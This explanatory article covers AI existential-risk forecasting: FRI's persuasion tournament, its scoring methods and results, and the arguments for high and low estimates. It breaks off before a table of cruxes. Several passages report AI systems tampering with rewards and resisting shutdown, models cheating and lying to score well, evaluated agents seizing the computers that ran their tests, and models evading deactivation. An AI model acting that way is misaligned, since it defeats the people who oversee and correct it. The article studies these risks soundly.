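# The 80,000 Hours Podcast on forecasting existential risk from AI

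## The interview with Ezra Karger and the tournament behind it

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is a series of long interviews about large global problems, produced by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on those problems. Its hosts have asked guests for years how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe. The show's fullest treatment of the question is episode 200, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). Host Luisa Rodriguez talks for nearly three hours with Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which he runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Much of the conversation concerns FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast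 threats to human survival and tried to change one another's minds from June to October 2022. By the end, the AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions, gave 0.38%.

### Why Karger wanted reference numbers

When Karger and Tetlock applied for funding in the summer of 2021, the best-known estimates of existential risk came from *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's future by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In a table of personal estimates, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. Many people cited the table, Karger told Rodriguez, although Ord was not a specialist in every field it covered. Rodriguez had likewise found only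 a handful of estimates in the literature when researching the probability of nuclear war, and they measured different things.

Karger found writers using "AI risk" for anything from annoyance at the technology to human extinction, and Rodriguez pointed out that a "high" risk might mean 2% to one speaker and 80% to another. FRI therefore spent about six months on definitions before asking for forecasts. In the XPT, *extinction* means the human population falling below 5,000, and *catastrophe* means more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. Ord's "existential catastrophe" is broader than extinction because it covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and his estimates cover the century to 2120. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, therefore warns against comparing his figures directly with the XPT's.

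Karger modeled the project on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked economists since the 1960s to forecast inflation, growth and unemployment. He argued that policy debates about extinction also rest on forecasts, but the people in them rarely state theirs, so nobody can tell where they disagree. Publishing a set of forecasts gives newcomers something to compare their own with and lets later surveys track how opinion changes. People forecasting extinction by 2100 can't improve the way inflation forecasters do, by learning the answer within a year or so, and most of the tournament's odder design choices are attempts to work around that.

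### Recruitment and the four stages

The organisers asked participants for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. They wrote to people in academic labs, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, biological risks, nuclear war or climate change, and asked professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. FRI took experts roughly in proportion to the number of questions on each topic, so AI specialists were the largest group. The 80 experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 each in biological and nuclear risk, 9 in climate, and 15 generalists who studied long-run risks as a whole.

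The superforecasters came from Tetlock's earlier research, where they had spent a year or two forecasting things like foreign elections and the price of gold. FRI's posts give different counts of XPT participants. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Bridget Williams, in a later FRI post, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams must be right, because Hadshar also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

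The tournament then ran in four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields, and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and asked for another revision.
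4. Each team looked at the forecasts of the other teams and updated if it found new information there.

The private forecasts from the first stage gave FRI a baseline for measuring persuasion later. Participants wrote their reasons as they went, and teams combined these into a wiki page giving the best argument for the team's median, the plausible arguments for going higher or lower, and the points still in dispute. Karger put the total at more than five million words.

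Everyone had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe, with separate forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also got a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI experiment would cost. The economist Matt Clancy, who used the results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), counts 59 questions in all and says respondents typically spent dozens of hours on them.

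### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

FRI paid for three things. The first was persuasion. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners got cash.

The second was accuracy on short-run questions. FRI put money in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and based the bonuses on a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they actually believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance and says so has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Saying 50% instead raises the expected score to 0.25, and saying 0% raises it to 0.20.

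Such a bonus doesn't work for questions about 2100. Participants won't think harder in 2022 for ten dollars payable in 78 years, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be alive to collect the money. So the third payment relied on *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters earn money by predicting what another group will forecast. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains the reasoning. Two teams of forecasters with good records each predict the median of the other team's answers. That median replaces the outcome o in the Brier formula, so the score is ready in days. If each team expects the other to work honestly at the question, its best prediction of the other's median is its own best estimate of the truth, and it gains nothing by answering differently.

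But that is one of several equilibria. Two teams will also predict each other perfectly if they collude, or if each expects the other to answer 50% without much effort. The ground rules have to make those strategies impractical, and the choice of target group matters a great deal. As an example, Karger said a sensible forecaster asked to predict the view of a stranger in New York on a complicated topic might just say 50%. Karger and colleagues call the method a silver standard, to be believed only where it can be shown to reduce noise or bias or to predict objective results.

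They had some evidence of that from an experiment Karger described to Rodriguez, in which 1,500 members of the public forecast short-run questions. Five hundred had no incentive, 500 earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and 500 earned it for predicting what a set of superforecasters would say. The unpaid group did worst, and the two paid groups did about equally well. But superforecasters are a good target on short-run questions because they have a proven record there. The experiment could not test whether paying people to predict superforecasters' answers would also work for questions about the year 2100, where superforecasters have no such record.

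In the XPT, each participant gave three answers to a long-run question: a personal forecast, a prediction of the superforecasters' forecast and a prediction of the experts' forecast. Only the two predictions carried a financial incentive. Hadshar describes the XPT's long-run forecasts as incentivised, but the published headline figures are the personal forecasts, which the incentive affected indirectly at best.

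In both groups, there was a suggestive link between predicting others' views well and giving lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth by reciprocal score, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24% for AI experts and 0.088% for superforecasters, according to Hadshar. Those medians come from 5 experts and 16 superforecasters. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts together.

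### The forecasts for 2100

The figures are medians, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) states, so half of each group gave a higher number and half a lower one. Karger loosely calls them averages in the interview. In the AI and nuclear rows of the table, "experts" means specialists in that field.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
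|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, all causes | 6% | 1% | 6 | 5 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Extinction from non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.0043% | about 1 | about 0 |
| Catastrophe, all causes | 20% | 9% | 2.2 | 11 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 9.9 |

Later in Rodriguez and Harris's transcript, Karger, recalling the tournament from memory, misstates the estimates of AI extinction risk as 6% for AI experts and 1% for superforecasters. Those are the totals for extinction from all causes, double the experts' figure for AI and nearly triple the superforecasters'. He had quoted the AI figures correctly earlier in the conversation. AI experts did put the risk from AI at 6% in the first stage, before any discussion, but superforecasters started at 0.5%, so only the totals match both numbers.

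Karger's favourite row was extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids and solar flares. He had expected that experts might be worse at handling small probabilities and so give higher estimates for every risk. The groups agreed almost exactly on asteroids, which counts against that explanation. Asteroids are an easy test, though, because the geological record gives both groups the same base rate to start from, and AI has no comparable record. Karger acknowledged that the absolute levels might all be off, because researchers do not yet know how to get good forecasts from people when the true probability is tiny. A survey of the public that FRI ran alongside the tournament added to that worry.

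### How much the groups moved

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts initially put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, the experts were at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger described this as going from a tenfold difference to a tenfold difference.

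The gap narrowed only because the experts lowered their forecasts. The superforecasters lowered theirs too, which moved them further from the experts. It isn't clear that argument changed the experts' minds. Karger noted that the change in their forecasts is statistically significant if one treats the forecasts as independent, which is hard to do for people who have spent weeks on teams together. News during those months may also have reassured experts that more people were taking AI safety seriously. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account, concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

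Some of the exchanges Karger read stalled when an expert cited Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that it was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. In others, someone pointed out a forgotten fact and the other person updated. The 2025 paper suggests that participants generally didn't change their views because people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result that could embarrass them is due in their lifetime. As support, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

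Whether the gap narrowed depends on what the numbers are for. A cost-benefit calculation multiplies a probability by a loss, so the ratio between two forecasts matters. With eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 240 million lives, and a 0.38% chance is an expected loss of about 30 million. A safety programme that removes a tenth of the risk is therefore worth about eight times as much on the experts' figure of 3%. A disagreement between 50% and 60% is larger in percentage points but changes the result by only a fifth.

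The difference in percentage points between the two groups' forecasts matters when a policy sets a maximum acceptable risk. Karger gave the example of a government that wants the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5%. It would have to cut the risk by more than half if the experts' estimate of 12% is right, but would already meet the target if the superforecasters' estimate of 2% is right.

The choice of measure also changes which disagreements look big. FRI's announcement says the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. As ratios, their gaps on extinction by 2100 are almost the same, 7.9 for AI and 7.4 for nuclear war. The ratio for AI extinction also shrinks as the horizon lengthens, while the gap in percentage points grows. For 2030, experts said 0.02% and superforecasters 0.0001%, a factor of 200 but a gap of almost nothing in points. For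 2050, they said 1.1% and 0.03%, a factor of 37. By 2100, the factor falls to 7.9 and the gap reaches 2.6 points.

Clancy's paper asks whether faster science is worth the added danger from new technology, and Rodriguez recalled that the answer depended heavily on whose forecasts were used. Clancy treats the XPT as the gold standard for forecasts of biological catastrophes but allows that it may be wrong. Karger advises people who use the forecasts this way to run the calculation with both groups' numbers. If the conclusion is the same, the disagreement does not matter for that purpose, but if it changes, the analyst should be unsure of it.

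### Who was in the sample, and who left

Karger calls the experts a convenience sample because they were people who heard about a four-month project and wanted to do it. The AI experts' 3% figure comes from about thirty of these volunteers. Karger would have preferred to start from a defined population, as Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts does when she surveys published computer scientists, and then report how the participants differed from it.

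About 42% of the experts who volunteered had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to figures that readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quoted from the full report. Many effective altruists regard AI as a leading threat to humanity, so having many of them in the sample could have raised the experts' median estimate of the risk. Karger concedes this and adds that the experts were younger than the word "expert" suggests. In their defence, he says their estimates resemble those in earlier expert surveys, but this is reassuring only if those surveys sampled people from different circles.

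Selection may have worked in the other direction too. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend fifty hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and their absence would have raised the superforecasters' median. For this reason he resists taking a midpoint between the two groups' forecasts. The true probability could be above 3% or below 0.38%.

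The tournament lost 51% of its experts and 19% of its superforecasters. Karger accepts that this is a big problem for measuring persuasion, but he thinks it did little harm to the final medians, because those who stayed barely changed their forecasts and those who left probably wouldn't have either. His claim about those who left is a guess, since nobody could observe them any longer. Hadshar's counts give his conclusion better support. About 17 of the 89 superforecasters left, yet the AI medians include 88, so those medians seem to include the last forecasts of people who had left. Those forecasts would then count towards the result without reflecting any later changes of mind, which would make the measured change in views too small.

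Participants also had complaints. One, commenting under FRI's announcement, remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. They had also formed no connection with their team of a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls because they doubted that comment threads were adequate for the subject. Karger, who followed the discussions as an administrator, told Rodriguez that some were excellent and some resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing". He replied that critics can always say participants should have tried harder, and that no earlier study had got this much work out of experts on these questions. Even so, he would now ask fewer questions and structure the debates. For a later study of nuclear risk, FRI chose to survey 100 experts rather than keep them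 on a platform for four months. For AI, by contrast, it brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply to debate that one risk at length in 2023.

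## Why some experts and guests put the risk high and others low

FRI's analysts summarized the main arguments XPT participants had written about AI. Karger says in Rodriguez and Harris that the debates kept returning to three questions: how fast AI would improve, whether developers could get AI systems to act on human values (the *alignment* problem), and whether people would use powerful systems even if they were dangerous. Someone moderately pessimistic about all three can end up with a far higher risk estimate than someone moderately optimistic, because the probabilities multiply.

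The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did one such multiplication, which Hadshar lists for comparison with the XPT. He gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced skills and can plan and understand their own situation. If so, he gave an 80% chance that there are strong incentives to build and deploy them. He then gave a 40% chance that safe versions are much harder to build than versions that look attractive but seek power in unintended ways, and a 65% chance that some deployed systems then seek power on a scale that does, say, a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying the four gives about 14%. His estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2070, which requires more to go wrong, was 5%.

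If someone gives the four steps probabilities of 80%, 90%, 60% and 80%, the product is 35%. If someone else gives them 50%, 70%, 20% and 50%, it is 3.5%. These two people could find each other fairly reasonable on most of the steps and still disagree tenfold about the result.

### The case for a high estimate

In 2022, the worried XPT teams pointed to recent progress such as GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It could do simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it, and the teams expected larger models to gain more abilities in the same way. They also thought AI might become good enough at AI research to improve itself, with each version better at designing the next. Developers would then have only a few attempts to align the systems before losing control of them.

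The argument that such a system would be dangerous does not assume that it hates anyone. One team's AI expert said that a system trained to maximise a reward may find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. People who noticed would want to reprogram it or switch it off. A capable system would foresee that, and could protect its reward only by preventing people from interfering. Another team imagined an AI that stops metal from corroding by removing oxygen from the atmosphere, killing people as a side effect.

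According to Robert Wiblin, another of the show's hosts, most people working on AI safety think AI systems will probably end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's without a massive effort to prevent it. In 2022 the support for this was largely theoretical. By November 2026 Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method for training models on human feedback, could point to the behaviour of existing models. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) summarises lectures in which he argued that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

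In the Hugging Face hack of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. Christiano compared this to an attempted AI takeover, but said the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. So the incident is good evidence that training can produce goals its designers did not intend, but weaker evidence that those goals will include power over people.

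Worried participants also expected people to deploy dangerous systems anyway. They thought companies and governments would hand critical systems to AI because it would be efficient, and that a single careless actor might be enough to cause a disaster. One team thought armed forces were especially likely to adopt AI without understanding it. As a recent example of the pressure on companies, 80,000 Hours cites OpenAI's discovery in 2026 that its new model Astra was alarmingly good at hacking. OpenAI paused its biggest training project, but released Astra even though it could not tell from its tests whether the model was safe.

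Toby Ord gave the best-known high estimate among the show's guests. In 2020 he published a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120. His case for high risk does not rely on AI arriving soon. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he said that AI transformative enough to remake society is likely a decade away. He regards AI self-improvement as uniquely dangerous but thinks it might not work.

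A survey from February 2026 gives a more recent picture of the concerned view. Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

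Most of those 59 had already decided the danger was serious enough to work on full time, and some readers objected that the invitations favoured one intellectual circle within the field. The median therefore reflects the beliefs of a particular community rather than those of AI researchers in general.

Averaging that 25% with the 3% that the XPT's AI experts gave for extinction from AI by 2100 would be a mistake, because the two questions cover different outcomes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 3% chance that AI kills everyone this century, a 3% chance that something else does, and a 19% chance that humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. That person would consistently answer 3% to the XPT's question and 25% to the summit's. The average, 14%, would not be their probability for any of these outcomes. One summit respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant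 chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

### The case for a low estimate

Less worried XPT participants doubted that AI would get powerful enough soon enough. Much of the case for fast progress relied on *scaling laws*, which describe how models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. Some teams expected the improvement to slow, or thought that AI able to match people in every area would need a breakthrough whose timing nobody could predict. They also pointed to decades of confident predictions that had failed. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, found that many other superforecasters suspected the latest progress was more of the same hype. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful it would become this century.

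Later evidence has weakened this part of the case most. The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic in 2026 and found that Anthropic's AI was improving twice as fast as the year before, largely because AI was doing the work. 80,000 Hours reports that METR found no sign at Anthropic that the process would slow down.

The other arguments for low risk could hold even if AI becomes very capable. Some participants expected governments to regulate dangerous systems successfully, and people to keep AI away from critical infrastructure because the danger would be obvious. They also expected AI safety research to grow, with help from AI. One team imagined a hostile AI trying to seize mines, robot factories and the computer chip supply, and noted that the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan might all try to stop it.

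Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, told the show that there is an 80–90% chance of general superintelligence within 20 years. But he doubts stories of an overnight AI takeover because they leave out the decades of investment and construction he thinks it takes to connect AI to the physical world.

Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, accepts part of this argument, although she expects much faster change. In episode 235, from February 2026, she points out that cars helped criminals but also gave the police a way to chase them. She is fairly optimistic about using early transformative AI to make the next generation safe. But she worries that people, who had decades to adapt to cars, might have only 12 months between AI automating AI research and the arrival of uncontrollable superintelligence. Her plan also fails if AI becomes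 good at AI research before it is good at anything that would help protect people.

Another reason for low estimates is that it would be very hard to kill everyone, or even all but 5,000 people, which the XPT counts as extinction. One team put the population of the Sahara at two million and the number of people in uncontacted tribes at about ten thousand. Another team argued that an AI fighting humanity would have little reason to search every island and jungle village, since people living there would threaten it no more than raccoons do. The worried side replied that an AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of, and that it could kill remote populations without looking for them by making the planet uninhabitable.

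This dispute seems to explain only a small part of the gap in the XPT. Superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of extinction, so they put extinction at about 18% as likely as catastrophe. AI experts gave 12% and 3%, which makes extinction 25% as likely. If extinction is treated as the worst kind of catastrophe, the experts thought a catastrophe was 5.6 times as likely as the superforecasters did, but only 1.4 times as likely to cause extinction if it happened. These ratios are rough because they are based on group medians, but most of the disagreement seems to be about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity at all. The argument from remote villages also doesn't apply to a permanent loss of control, which could happen without anyone dying.

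Skilled forecasters disagree about the risk, though some people put more weight on the low number because superforecasters gave it. Samotsvety, another forecasting group, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe, according to a reader's comment under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. That estimate comes from 13 people and covers a different event from the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real disagreement. A commenter in the forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* also disputed the usual evidence that superforecasters beat experts. The best-known comparison used different methods to combine each group's forecasts, and the two groups performed about equally well when both used prediction markets.

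People who put the risk low could still consider it a priority. Hadshar reports that when FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share.

### Similar forecasts of AI, different forecasts of its effects

The XPT's experts and superforecasters disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about its consequences. The table gives each group's median answers. The last three rows cover only the 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts who answered a survey after the tournament. Their unconditional extinction forecasts come from the tournament itself. In the survey, they estimated how likely extinction would be if *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) arrived by 2070. AGI here means cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms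 the world about as much.

| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Year advanced AI arrives, by a long list of abilities | 2046 | 2060 |
| Year AI has written three *New York Times* bestsellers | 2038 | 2050 |
| Chance of a year of more than 15% world economic growth before 2100 | 25% | 2–3% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% | 0.225% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% |
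| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% |

A gap of 12 or 14 years is modest for forecasts that look decades ahead. On growth, the experts' probability was about ten times the superforecasters', close to the ratio for extinction. An economy growing at 15% a year would double in five years. Karger thinks the superforecasters expected society to absorb AI gradually and under regulation, so even very capable systems would not produce a sudden jump.

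Cotra sees the same division outside the tournament. She recalled a panel on which about seven of ten speakers expected AI to be able to do everything humans can by 2030, but eight expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When she pressed them, several switched to a much weaker definition of AGI. Wiblin, interviewing her, described forecasts of AI's peak effect on economic growth that range from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of more than 1,000% a year.

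Cotra traces the disagreement to the history each side starts from. The gradualists look at the last 150 years, in which the richest economies grew by about 2% a year. Electricity, television, computers and the internet all arrived in that time without a visible jump in the rate. On this view, new technology keeps growth at 2%, and AI will do the same. The other side looks at the last 10,000 years. Growth in 3000 BC was perhaps 0.1% a year, and it sped up because more people had more ideas, which produced more food, which supported more people. If AI and robots could do everything needed to make more AI and robots, the same loop could run much faster than human reproduction allows.

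Each camp also has an explanation for why the other is wrong, which helps explain why years of conversation haven't settled the disagreement. Gradualists have heard so many predictions of a revolution that a detailed new one doesn't persuade them. Their opponents discount talk of bottlenecks because too many people cite them without showing that any would hold growth to 2%, or even 10%. Cotra, who admits to leaning towards the faster side, thinks people's expectations of speed correlate very strongly with how much they worry about AI. People on opposite sides can even want the same pace. Those who want to accelerate AI expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread and would like to cut that to 35, while worried people fear an upheaval within a few years or even weeks and would like to stretch it to ten years.

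The follow-up survey suggests that disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap in extinction estimates. Among those who answered it, the experts' unconditional estimate was about nine times the superforecasters'. When both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the experts' estimate was still six times as high. The superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by then, so much of their optimism came from doubting that it would arrive in time. But they also thought AGI would be less dangerous, at least this century. Extending the deadline for extinction to 2200 tripled their estimate to 3% and barely changed the experts'.

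Within the concerned community, timelines were only weakly related to risk estimates. At the 2026 summit, the correlation between the year someone expected AGI and their estimate of the risk was −0.25. This is compatible with the strong link Cotra describes, because the summit included few people who expect slow change. Nearly everyone there expected AGI within about 20 years.

### The case against giving a number

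Some critics think nobody knows enough to support either estimate, 3% or 0.38%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this argument in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Forecasters can estimate a probability from past cases, as car insurers do, or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. Extinction from AI has no past cases, and no theory is good enough to replace them. That leaves personal judgement, and they see no reason for policymakers to treat a judgement as a measurement because it is expressed as a percentage. The XPT results fit this argument fairly well, since the groups agreed on asteroids and other natural causes, which have a record to estimate from.

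Karger concedes much of this. If an event's true chance is one in a billion, it almost certainly won't happen, and nobody will be able to tell a forecaster who said 1% from one who said one in a million. He also noted that thousands of economists still disagree about why countries grew in the past, even with all the data. Forecasters in the XPT were trying to predict growth, regulation and technology together for most of a century.

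Critics can also point to inconsistencies in the superforecasters' own answers. They put a 50% chance on advanced AI by 2060 but only 13% on AGI by 2070, so their answers depended heavily on the definition. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they also gave a 3.75% chance that world growth would exceed 15% in some year by 2070. In the tournament itself, they had given such growth a 2–3% chance by 2100, even though a later deadline can't make an event less likely. The two figures are medians from different sets of respondents, which may explain the contradiction, but differences of a percentage point or two mean little here.

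A larger discrepancy appeared when FRI put superforecasters' predictions of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress into a model Cotra had built in 2020. Her model estimates when developers will be able to afford the computing power needed for AI that transforms the economy. It gave about a 35% chance of such AI by 2070, more than nine times what the superforecasters said when asked directly. They may have had good reasons for the difference, such as doubting that computing power would be enough, but readers can't tell from the final figure alone.

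The way people describe their outlook can also differ from the probability they give. Karger recalled a *New York Times* podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction. When asked whether she meant there was no chance of it, she said, as Karger remembered it, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%," which is five times the AI experts' figure. Members of the public in FRI's survey lowered their estimate from 2% to one in 30 million after seeing the odds of some other rare events.

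If Katja Grace is right, asking more experts doesn't solve the problem either. She surveys AI researchers herself, but she came on the show to explain why expert opinion isn't a great guide to AI's impact. Even people forecasting the same event over the same period can be very far apart. Ord's estimate of 10% is 20,000 times the 0.0005% estimate by James Fodor that Hadshar lists.

These objections are strong against putting 3% or 0.38% into a calculation and trusting the answer to one decimal place, but weaker as a reason to do nothing. A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to restrict AI, and either choice implies some view of how large the danger is. The summary of Ord's 2026 interview lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual among the mistakes people make about timelines. Karger suggested finding out whether people who disagree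 tenfold about the risk would support the same policies, such as making AI developers legally liable for harm.

He had also hoped that short-run questions might show whose judgement to trust on the long-run ones, though he expected the results to be muddled. When FRI scored the questions that had come due, it found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, as it reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

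## What the two sides still disagreed about after two months of debate

The XPT covered so many risks that critics could blame the lasting disagreement about AI on lack of time. FRI therefore ran a second study, on AI alone, in April and May 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) used the study to test four possible explanations: the two sides had not engaged properly with each other's arguments, they expected different things to happen by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they saw the world differently in ways that have little to do with AI.

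### Who took part and how far they moved

FRI chose 11 sceptics from the XPT, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. For the concerned group, FRI looked for 11 people who were likely to put the risk above 10% and would be stronger advocates than the XPT's experts. It asked staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the project, to recommend people, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

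The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading and could question AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's view and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds.

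Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so they moved towards the concerned group only when measured by the median. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. Only one gave a reason that might have come from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose.

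### Poor engagement

XPT participants had complained that the debate was shallow, and some readers thought this explained the result. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months, split with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Others suspected that the experts had spent too long talking to people who agreed with them.

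Karger thinks critics can say of any study that more time would have led participants to agree. In Rodriguez and Harris, he asked whether people who still disagreed after 50 to 100 hours would have agreed after 1,000, and said he had seen no evidence that they would. He thinks the new study rules out poor engagement as the explanation for the disagreement, though he told listeners to read the exchanges and judge for themselves.

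His best evidence is a survey at the end of the project, in which participants listed the strongest arguments on each side. Concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics thought killing everyone was very hard and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Sceptics correctly reported the concerned group's worries that alignment is difficult and that competition makes developers careless. But a commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out that the sceptics left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

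Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against poor engagement as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the concerned participants spent less than half as long on the project as the sceptics, which made the study a weaker test of whether sceptical arguments could persuade them. FRI had also picked sceptics whose forecasts were still low after four months of the XPT, so they were probably harder to persuade than a new group would have been.

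### Different expectations for the next few years

Karger said he was saddest not to find strong evidence that the dispute came from disagreement about what AI would do by 2030, because events would soon have shown who was right. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned 33 into quick questions that took participants about ten minutes and four into longer ones that took about an hour.

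For each crux, participants gave the chance that it would happen, *c*, and their estimate of existential catastrophe if it did, *p₁*. FRI then calculated the estimate they should hold if it did not happen, *p₀*. A consistent forecaster's present estimate, *p*, must be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

*p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀*

One crux was whether the evaluator METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and said it would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. Treating these medians as one person's answers gives:

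*0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × p₀*, so *p₀* = 0.09% ÷ 0.99, or about 0.091%.

This sceptic therefore has a 1% chance of raising their estimate by 0.9 percentage points and a 99% chance of lowering it by about 0.009. The average size of the change is 0.018 points. A finding that would make sceptics ten times as worried adds little to this average because they are almost sure it won't happen. To be consistent, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to any news that would raise it to 1%.

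FRI scored cruxes on a logarithmic scale, because it thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The *value of information* is the average of *D(p₁, p)* and *D(p₀, p)*, weighted by *c* and *1 − c*, where

*D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))*

FRI also divided each score by the maximum possible score, which a forecaster would get by learning for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe. The sceptic in the example would get about 1.8% of that maximum from the evaluator crux.

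The table shows the three cruxes due by 2030 with the highest median value of information for each group. Medians in the same row can come from different people.

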